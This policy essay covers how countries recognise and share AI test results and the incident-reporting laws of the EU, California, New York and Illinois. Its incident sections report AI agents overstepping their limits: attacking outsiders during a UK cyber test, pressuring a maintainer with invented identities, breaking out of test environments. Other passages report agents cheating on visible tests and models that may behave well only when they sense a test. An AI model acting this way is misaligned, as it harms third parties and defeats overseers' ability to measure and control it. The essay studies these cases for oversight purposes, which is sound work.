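Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another country's test result instead of running its own test. *Safer together* argued in 2024 that this would spare developers from repeating the same test in every country and save evaluation bodies money. Evaluation bodies could then specialise, with one concentrating on cyber risks, for instance, and another on incidents. The essay also warned that a country that leaves a critical area to a partner is exposed if the two governments fall out. The American export controls of June 2026 showed how quickly access can change, even between allies.

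Before a country relies on a foreign test result, it needs to know that the test measured what its own test would have measured. At least four things have to match.

| What must match | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Task | One body tests doses for adults and another tests doses for children. Both scores can be right, but they answer different questions. |
| Prompting effort | One team spends weeks improving its instructions and another uses a single plain prompt. The second may underestimate the model. |
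| Scoring | One body counts every attempt and another counts a success if any of ten attempts works. |
| Model version | One body tests the version before release and another tests the public one, with its safeguards on. |

The scoring difference can be large. If a model succeeds in 12% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.88^10). One laboratory could report 12% and the other 72% for the same ability.

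Small differences in instructions can also affect test results. In Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Two countries could disagree about whether a model is honest because only one of them told the model how its code would be checked.

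The Network's guidance warns that even the same model version may have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it, for instance because one company has compressed it to save computing power. A Kenyan regulator that wants to use an American result should therefore ask which company hosted the model in the test and which one hosts it for the clinics.

These conditions are stricter for reassuring results than for alarming ones. If British testers show that a model can plan a serious attack, other governments can learn from that even if their own test would have differed, because the testers have seen the model do it. If the testers find that it cannot, the reason may be weak prompting, the wrong language or an easily confused grader. A sensible first agreement would let a finding of danger prompt action abroad fairly easily, but require the tests to match much more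 closely before a finding of safety replaces a local test.

### A worked example

Suppose evaluation bodies in two countries each give the same agent 100 attempts at the same task. The agent succeeds 12 times in the first country and 20 times in the second. A newspaper might report that the agent is two-thirds more dangerous in the second country. The government of a third country, which has not tested the agent, has to decide how to interpret the results.

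The difference between the two rates is 20% − 12%, or 8 percentage points. Chance alone would produce some difference, and its likely size depends on the number of attempts. Assuming that the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 0.052,

or about 5.2 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, which gives a range from about −2 to 18 points. If the bodies repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference.

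The range includes both zero and a gap of 15 points, so the third government cannot conclude either that the two bodies' success rates differ or that they are equal. If each body had made 400 attempts and the percentages had stayed the same, the range would run from about 3 to 13 points, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the whole gap.

If the four conditions above match, the third government can still combine the results into 32 successes in 200 attempts, or 16%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 21%. If it had decided beforehand to restrict any model that succeeds more than 5% of the time, it would have enough evidence to act without waiting for the two laboratories to settle their disagreement. If its limit were 15%, it would need more tests.

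The interval accounts only for random variation. If the second body had used better instructions, the results would also differ because of method, and combining them would hide that difference. The figures also would not describe the success rate in a language that neither body had tested.

### The British test that reached outsiders

In July 2026 a test by Britain's AI Security Institute put people outside the laboratory at risk. The institute was comparing two simulated computer networks it uses to measure models' cyber skills. It tested seven models on them, in 122 runs in total, and asked each model to find a protected piece of data. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026).

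The institute counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

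Some of the institute's own choices had helped make this possible. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible within its intended limits, but the models misbehaved in some correctly prepared runs too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and that internet access was standard in the institute's cyber testing at the time.

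General security monitoring triggered an alert on the morning of 28 July, about three days after the first of these actions. The institute stopped every run within an hour. It published its report a week later, after notifying GitHub, the American platform that hosted the project.

Some of the people affected may have lived abroad. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) describes one agent signing off in Danish to a Danish-speaking maintainer. The comment also lists the American evaluation body among those the institute brought in. The maintainer's language does not establish where they live, but public software projects have contributors in many countries, and a British test of an American model could easily have harmed somebody in a third country whose government knew nothing about it.

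In October the institute and Anthropic each published an investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, rebuilt the situation in a simulation with no internet connection. They took the model's summary of its work so far and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it direct questions.

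After about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but even after 16 it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they described the attack as harmful when asked.

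A government that tested a model only by asking it questions could therefore misjudge the model even if its answers were correct. Finding this problem required a long task, a realistic setting and access to the model's written reasoning. The Network's first guidance mainly covers question-and-answer tests.

The institute then ran the models on 100 other simulated cyber challenges to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% of runs or fewer, and two of them never did. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, the model's written reasoning described the results as fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network.

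Anthropic's later models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but the company and the institute disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training. The other is that the newer models more often recognise that their conduct is being tested and behave well because of it. The newer models raised the possibility of a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, so a foreign government should not treat the lower attack rates as proof that the newer models are safer in use.

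Anthropic first responded to the incident by calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is adding finer controls over what agents can reach, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved within its limits. It is also searching past evaluations for similar behaviour. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) sets the standard that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

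Other countries' evaluation bodies face the same choice between realism and containment. The Network's July guidance advised evaluators to disable internet access where a test does not need it, but mainly to stop models from looking up the answers. Protecting third parties is a stronger reason, and members could agree on a common minimum standard of protection when they turn to testing agents.

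## Reporting to one government and sharing with others

If the American testers do recreate the conditions in the Kenyan clinics and find the dosing fault, they will tell their managers, who answer to the Commerce Department and have no duty to warn other countries. The finding will therefore reach the Kenyan health ministry only if several people along the way each decide to pass it on.

### Who can hold a finding back

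The developer can object first to sharing the findings, because the testers saw the assistant on the developer's terms. It may fairly worry that competitors could learn about an unreleased product, or that attackers could exploit a weakness before anyone has fixed it. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes the government's early access to models subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. It provides for officials to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention foreign governments.

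Senior officials in the parent ministry may hold back a finding because they cannot decide what to do with it. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former leader of the State Department's AI diplomacy recalls that the American centre tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive, even though they had no American developer to protect.

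The White House can overrule the ministry. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the new order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Concern was growing at the time that people could misuse advanced models for cyber attacks or biological weapons. That concern justifies withholding details an attacker could use, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the conclusion that a model is dangerous.

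Intelligence agencies can restrict a finding further by classifying it. American officials can show the results of the classified cyber assessments only to people with the right clearance. Those people might include British or Canadian counterparts, but probably not officials in a Kenyan ministry.

Officials responsible for trade or foreign policy have a different reason to stay silent. A warning that an American product endangers children could drive customers away from its developer and help a Chinese rival. The known American delays had other explanations, but ABC News reported that some critics told the Associated Press the government could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry.

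Even a government that receives the finding may be unable to pass it on. Intelligence partners customarily need the originating country's consent before sharing its information with anyone else. If the US government told British officials about the assistant through an intelligence channel, they would need American permission to tell the Kenyan government.

A finding can also affect countries that haven't seen the evidence. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide in June, American officials were concerned that users could get around its safeguards against cyber attacks and biological weapons. The Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar explained in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that few specifics were public. Foreign governments therefore had little basis for judging whether other models on sale in their countries had the same weakness.

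### What changed with the new names

Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their bodies in 2025. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, explained the British change in a February statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said the new name better described the institute's existing work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also said the institute would not decide "what counts as bias and discrimination". It would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the interior ministry, and work with defence and intelligence bodies.

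Kyle also promised to test models from any country and to share the research "with our allies". The promise to share leaves out affected states that are not allies. The institute's remit also matters abroad. If a government worries that a British-tested model discriminates against one of its minorities, it should not expect the institute to have checked for this.

The American change came in June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the renamed centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) saw a deeper shift, from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

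The centre signed testing agreements with more developers after it was renamed, and a new name is weak evidence by itself, but its stated purpose in international work did change. When the Network's members published their points of agreement on testing in February 2026, the centre said in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it took part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement.

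The statement was candid but not very unusual, since delegates to international bodies normally represent their countries. It does little harm while the Network works only on methods, because any member can check whether a proposed method is sound. If the Network began to share findings, members would have to trust the American centre to report faults in American products even when doing so hurt American interests.

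### The evaluations of Chinese models

The centre's published work on Chinese models gives some idea of how it handles that conflict. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common technique for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

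There is a good case for reading these evaluations as science. The centre names the models, reports figures and uses both public and private benchmarks, and other laboratories can download the open-weight models and try to reproduce the results. It has also published findings that do not favour the American side. According to NIST, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking improved on earlier open-weight models and was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, though highly censored in Chinese. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model only about eight months behind the frontier.

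The political purpose is also clear. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the September 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, but the published summary describes no equivalent test for American political narratives.

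The timing of publication is better evidence of a conflict of interest than the choice of questions. Despite the pause in public reports, NIST lists assessments of three Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) published after the June order, but no separate assessment of an American model from the same period. The reason may be partly innocent, since an open-weight model requires no confidentiality agreement. Even so, foreign governments can read American warnings about Chinese models but not about the American models their citizens use.

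Britain's published work had the opposite imbalance. According to Just Security, the British institute's publications covered only American systems until 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model it assessed separately. Each body's record therefore gives an incomplete picture of where the risks are.

UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 is the best example so far of fast sharing between governments. Moonshot AI, the model's Chinese developer, released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The joint results came out on 23 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the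 attempts.

The bodies disclosed that one measure of overall ability was based on a single benchmark, and that they had tested the closed American models with some safeguards disabled, so the comparison covers only ability. Publication was also politically easy because neither government had a domestic developer to protect. A joint assessment of an unreleased American model would be a harder test of the bodies' relationship.

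### What to share and by which route

Governments can share part of a finding without publishing all of it. The table lists the kinds of information a test produces from least to most sensitive, though the order can vary.

| Information | Example | Suitable route | Main reason for limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | How testers translated medical questions into Kiswahili and graded the answers | Publication, with the Network agreeing common practice | Developers could train models on the exact test questions |
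| Summary results | The fault, the affected version and what clinics should do | A direct warning to affected states, then publication | Early news may help attackers or damage a company before testers confirm the fault |
| Detailed results | Scores on each task, failed answers and settings | A bilateral agreement; the Network if the model is already public | Confidential information about unreleased products |
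| Hazardous specifics | Wording that defeats a safeguard, or steps towards a weapon | A secure bilateral channel, for people who can fix the problem or defend against it | Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely |
| Incident logs | Records of which clinics received wrong advice | A bilateral agreement, with a separate extract for each affected state | Patients' privacy, trade secrets and criminal investigations |

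An affected state rarely needs the most sensitive information first. Kenya's health ministry can protect children if it knows which version of the model is faulty and what doctors should do instead. It does not need the model's internal records or, if the fault involved a dangerous chemical, the recipe. Officials who cite secrecy as a reason for not warning anyone should therefore have to explain why even a summary would be harmful.

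A government can sometimes protect foreign users from software flaws without sharing the finding. The June order created a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find vulnerabilities and coordinate the release of fixes. A fix that the supplier distributes everywhere will also protect a hospital in Brazil that uses the same software. But Brazilian officials would still not know that a model could find such flaws, or whether anyone had already exploited that flaw.

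The Network suits the top of the table because its ten members include governments with different security arrangements. Six of them, including Kenya, Japan and the EU, are outside the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the US. A finding that is safe to share with one close partner may not be safe to share with all ten members. Sharing with rivals outside the Network would need another route, such as an alert channel between the US and China.

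A government also has to distinguish routine exchanges from formal reports. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes information sharing as a continuing exchange in several directions, meant for learning and prevention, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority. Testers could discuss the dosing fault at a monthly meeting, but perhaps nobody there would have the authority or the duty to alert clinics.

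### The UK-Canada partnership

Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) recommits the two countries' evaluation bodies to working together.

- **Standards:** the governments will collaborate on compatible AI security standards and identify priorities for common international ones.
- **Information:** they will improve their arrangements for sharing it, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels" for sensitive reporting, and exchange lessons on making their societies more resilient.
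- **Technical work:** they will set up regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The regular exchanges and the secure channels are the most useful commitments. British testers who find a serious fault will know whom to call in Ottawa and can discuss classified details they could not raise at a Network meeting. The two sides can also learn to interpret each other's results before an emergency.

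However, neither side promised to report any particular finding. The text sets no deadline, no level of severity that triggers a warning and no procedure for resolving disputes. The governments have promised only to explore joint testing. British ministers could withhold a finding about a model that Canadian hospitals were using without breaking any stated obligation.

The partnership also leaves open what happens when a third party controls the information. Much of what the two governments could tell each other comes from American companies. The published text does not settle whether the British institute could share its results with Canada if one of those companies had provided a model on condition that the results stay confidential.

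A similar agreement with a country that has less access to secure channels would need different terms. Kenya, for example, would gain little from a promise of Five Eyes reporting, but much from a promise that a named British official would send it unclassified summaries of faults in products Kenyan hospitals use.

### Why governments keep testers close

In 2026 Britain and the United States took steps to bring their evaluation bodies closer to the head of government. *Machinery of Government changes*, a British fact sheet published in July, describes the transfer of responsibility for the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. In October the Trump administration was planning to move three senior officials of the American centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which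 summarises an account by The Information. The officials would report to the White House technology director, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross.

The strongest reason for testing inside government is still that some tests need secret knowledge, such as which steps in building a biological weapon are difficult. Senator Ted Budd made a similar point about cyber risks in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), which asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing. He praised the National Security Agency's expertise and wanted the agency to work alongside CAISI.

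Proximity can also speed up action on a finding. If the dosing fault were urgent, a tester would rather reach someone who could call the developer's chief executive than send a memo through three layers of a ministry. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department were a reason for the planned move. Supporters quoted by ABC News thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

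Developers may also prefer to deal with officials they know. Budd described the centre's experts as a trusted resource for leading American companies, and OpenAI asked policymakers to strengthen the centre. Companies that trust a body to keep secrets have more reason to give it models with the safeguards turned off.

The same closeness makes it easier to suppress a finding. The Wall Street Journal named Cairncross among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing, and the centre's senior staff would now report to him and one other person. Outsiders also can do little to check how the White House uses its position. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that, around the start of November, the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit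 that had sued for them.

Close ties to politicians can also be unstable. The American centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months. In Britain, the Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that breaking up the technology ministry would cause uncertainty and a loss of focus. Such changes also harm foreign partners, because an informal promise to call a colleague abroad may lapse when the person who made it leaves.

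### Alternatives to ministers' discretion

A statute could give an evaluation body more independence. Parliament could appoint its head for a fixed term, let it publish without a minister's approval and require ministers to give written reasons when they block a finding on security grounds. Britain's promised legislation on the most powerful models is long delayed, according to The Next Web's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*.

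A testing body can be independent while remaining part of government. The US road safety agency, which ABC News used as a comparison, is part of the Department of Transportation, but it crashes cars, analyses the results and shares them with the public. A clear duty to publish may therefore matter more than whether the testers work inside government. But a statute imposing this duty would not by itself declassify a finding or oblige a developer to provide a model, and some companies might offer less access to a body that could publish without permission.

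A legal duty to inform affected countries would directly address foreign governments' interest. Neither the June order nor the UK-Canada partnership contains one. Lawmakers would have to define which faults count, how certain testers must be and how quickly they must act. They would also have to decide who identifies the affected countries, since testers may not know where a developer's customers are.

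Almost any government would insist on an exception for national security, and a broad one could make the duty to warn meaningless. One safeguard would be to require officials to record every decision not to warn and show the record to legislators with security clearance. This would not help Kenya at the time, but officials would know that someone might later ask them to defend their silence.

The quickest reform would be for the evaluation body and the developer to agree on rules for sharing findings before testing begins. The agreement could name the governments that will receive a summary of any serious fault and set a deadline for sending it, perhaps 48 hours. The developer could correct factual errors in that time but could not veto the summary. The testers would not share hazardous details or trade secrets. An evaluation body could propose these terms in its next agreement without a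 new law, although the developer could refuse them.

Advance consent would remove only the developer's objection. In the two best-documented American cases, the delay to the DeepSeek-R1 results and the pause in public reports, government officials held the information back. The sharing clause would therefore have to bind the government too. Ministers would agree before the test that a warning about a product in use abroad will go out unless they object in writing before the deadline.

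## Deciding whether an incident must be reported

Suppose the warning never leaves Washington, and a child in Nairobi dies after a clinic follows the assistant's advice. The developer must then work out whether any law requires it to tell a government. The EU AI Act can require a report after a death. California's law probably would not require one even if 60 children died, because it covers only certain kinds of model conduct, which don't include wrong medical advice. Neither law would require anyone to tell the Kenyan health ministry.

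*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI. California followed that September, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws as a national standard in practice, since the main developers operate in all three states. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that a model has broken out of a test.

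### The four laws side by side

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty applies from | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California |
| Trigger | A "serious incident" | A "critical safety incident" | Same definition as California | Same definition as California |
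| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities in the EU | The state Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Normal deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
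| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |

The EU definition depends on results. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, a serious incident is an event or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

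- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act leaves several of these terms vague, and companies have complained that they cannot build a reporting process around them.

The Act also doesn't specify how many days developers of general-purpose models have to report an incident. Those deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which a developer can follow to show that it complies with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is optional and a developer may show compliance in another way. A company that follows it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity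 breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. One reason to allow less time for a cyber attack than for a death is that the attack may still be spreading when the company finds out about it.

These periods begin when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The first report can be incomplete. The company then updates it at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

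The American definition is much narrower. New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and California and Illinois use the same list:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
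- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The Nairobi deaths would probably not count under this second condition, because the assistant did what its developer had built it to do, but did it badly.

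The two approaches differ most clearly when a model's weights are stolen. Under the Code, the theft itself can be a serious cybersecurity breach that the developer must report within five days. The American laws generally require a report only after someone has been hurt. But a warning would be most useful before then, because the developer cannot switch off a stolen copy.

### Whether a foreign government has to be told

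None of the four laws expressly requires anyone to inform a foreign government. The EU law requires reports to the AI Office and authorities inside the EU. Officials in California and Illinois may pass reports to their legislature, their governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) allows, but does not require, the state's office to send reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include a Kenyan ministry.

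The 24-hour rule might offer another way to alert foreign authorities. It requires urgent reports to go to an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency "with jurisdiction", but does not require that authority to be American. A developer that learned of an imminent danger in Kenya could reasonably argue that the Kenyan police qualify. However, the rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and a developer could probably satisfy it by calling an American agency.

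People abroad may be able to report incidents themselves, because all three states must let the public report them and the laws do not limit this to residents. A doctor in Nairobi, for example, could report one to California. State officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

The reports may not reach a national evaluation body either. In the EU they go to the AI Office, but the American centre, CAISI, will receive a state's reports only if state officials forward them to the federal government. The federal body with the most experience of testing these models therefore has no guaranteed role in judging how serious an incident is. Britain has no equivalent reporting duty, which is one reason MPs doubted that its institute would hear about incidents.

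A foreign government that relies on public documents would learn very little about incidents, and only after a long delay. The states exempt individual incident reports from their freedom of information laws and will publish only anonymised summaries. California's are due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. An incident in Illinois in early 2027 might not appear in a public summary until almost two years later, without the developer's name.

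A federal standard could bring these reports together. Each state can let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, though New York would still get copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a standard that also requires independent audits. Foreign governments would then deal with one American recipient instead of three, but that recipient would still have to agree to share anything with them.

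### What happened in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. The company did not report this to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026).

OpenAI's agents also targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. The public found out on 11 September, when independent security researchers published an account saying the agents had tried to exploit a security weakness. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

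The most serious OpenAI incident known at that point occurred in July. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models left their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and reported it to the AI Office. It later published a technical report and let the nonprofit evaluator METR investigate. METR published its investigation on 26 August.

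An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic told the Commission about its summer incidents before making them public, and published its own review in September. Google was slower to disclose its incident. Fischer and Presta write that its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public almost two months later, only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

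The table applies the definitions to four of these incidents, treating the New York and Illinois laws as if they had already been in force.

| Incident | Known consequence | "Serious incident" in the EU? | "Critical safety incident" in the three states? | What the EU received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German website (OpenAI, May) | Agents used another party's site to exchange messages | Probably not; no listed harm is known | No; no known injury or catastrophic harm | No report |
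| RubyGems (OpenAI, May) | Disputed | Not on OpenAI's account; possibly on the researchers' | No; no known injury or catastrophic harm | No formal report |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI, July) | Agents compromised part of a company's infrastructure | Disputed | No, according to California officials | A report |
| Three organisations (Anthropic, summer) | Unauthorised access | Disputed, for similar reasons | Apparently not | Information from the company before public disclosure |

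California officials' conclusion about Hugging Face follows from the wording of their law. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Deception can qualify without injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that leaves a test environment has not necessarily deceived its developer. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' threshold.

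### Whether the EU duty will cover the next breach

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach to the EU. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it did, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Fischer and Presta write that the definition of a reportable incident arguably did not cover even this breach, because it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no breach of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property.

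The disagreement matters because the Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The Commission's guidelines include them among serious incidents, and the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting them, but the guidelines are not binding and the Code is optional. A developer that did not want to report a breach could argue that neither can add a new kind of incident to the Act.

It would then have to show that the breach did not cause serious harm to property. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance on a parallel duty for high-risk AI systems considers how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is. If the AI Office read the duty for general-purpose models in the same way, a break-in that the victim repaired within a week might not qualify. If an agent copied a hospital's records without changing them, the hospital would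 have lost no property in the usual sense, so the duty might depend on whether the agent had breached the patients' fundamental rights.

The unsettled question of whether the Act covers unreleased models gives a developer a second possible argument against reporting a breakout during internal testing.

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach does not settle when an incident must be reported, because a company can report out of caution. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has said reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the developer first decides whether an event is serious, and OpenAI's record looks selective. Euractiv suggested that the company may be reading the duty narrowly, since it reported the Hugging Face breach but not the other two incidents. Earlier in September, the Commission had warned developers to take incident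 reporting seriously. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework to report such cases faster.

### Testing GovAI's recommendations

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief, Zaheed Kara notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. Because some jurisdictions already had reporting laws, Kara concludes that these laws have important gaps, and he makes seven recommendations.

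The broadest option is to make companies report near misses. This would probably have covered RubyGems even on OpenAI's account, provided that the law defined a near miss by what an agent did without permission. Such a requirement is most justified when luck or a victim's alertness prevented the harm. In the British institute's July test, for example, a volunteer maintainer refused to accept malicious code from Mythos 5. If the law defined incidents by harm, the authorities would learn less about a model when its potential victims were careful enough to prevent the harm.

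Under the EU's Code, a company already reports some information on near misses, mainly by including patterns of them in its reports on serious incidents. It may also have to update the safety report it files on each model if a near miss materially undermines its reasons for considering the model acceptable. That update goes to the AI Office, so information about a near miss can reach the regulator indirectly. But the company itself decides whether its earlier reasoning still holds, and it only has to finish the update within a "reasonable" time.

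GovAI also wants the laws to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In the EU, this would settle the dispute over unreleased models. It would change less in the American states, where the duty already covers a developer's frontier models, released or not. The states' reporting form already includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use, and large developers must regularly send the states summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The Hugging Face breach fell outside California's duty because of the harm threshold, so adding a clause on internal use would not by itself have made the breach reportable.

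The four laws require the developer to report incidents, but when a model attacks somebody during a test by an outside laboratory, the laboratory usually knows first, as in the Gemini case and the British institute's own incident. A sensible extension would require testers, including government evaluation bodies, to inform the developer and the authorities at once.

Of the recommendations, independent investigation has the clearest precedent. OpenAI let METR examine the Hugging Face breach, and GovAI says the limited, voluntary investigations of such incidents have produced concrete lessons, though their narrow scope left important questions open. The EU rules do not require an outside investigation. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers, but these will check whether a company follows its published safety framework and the related rules, not investigate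 why a particular incident happened.

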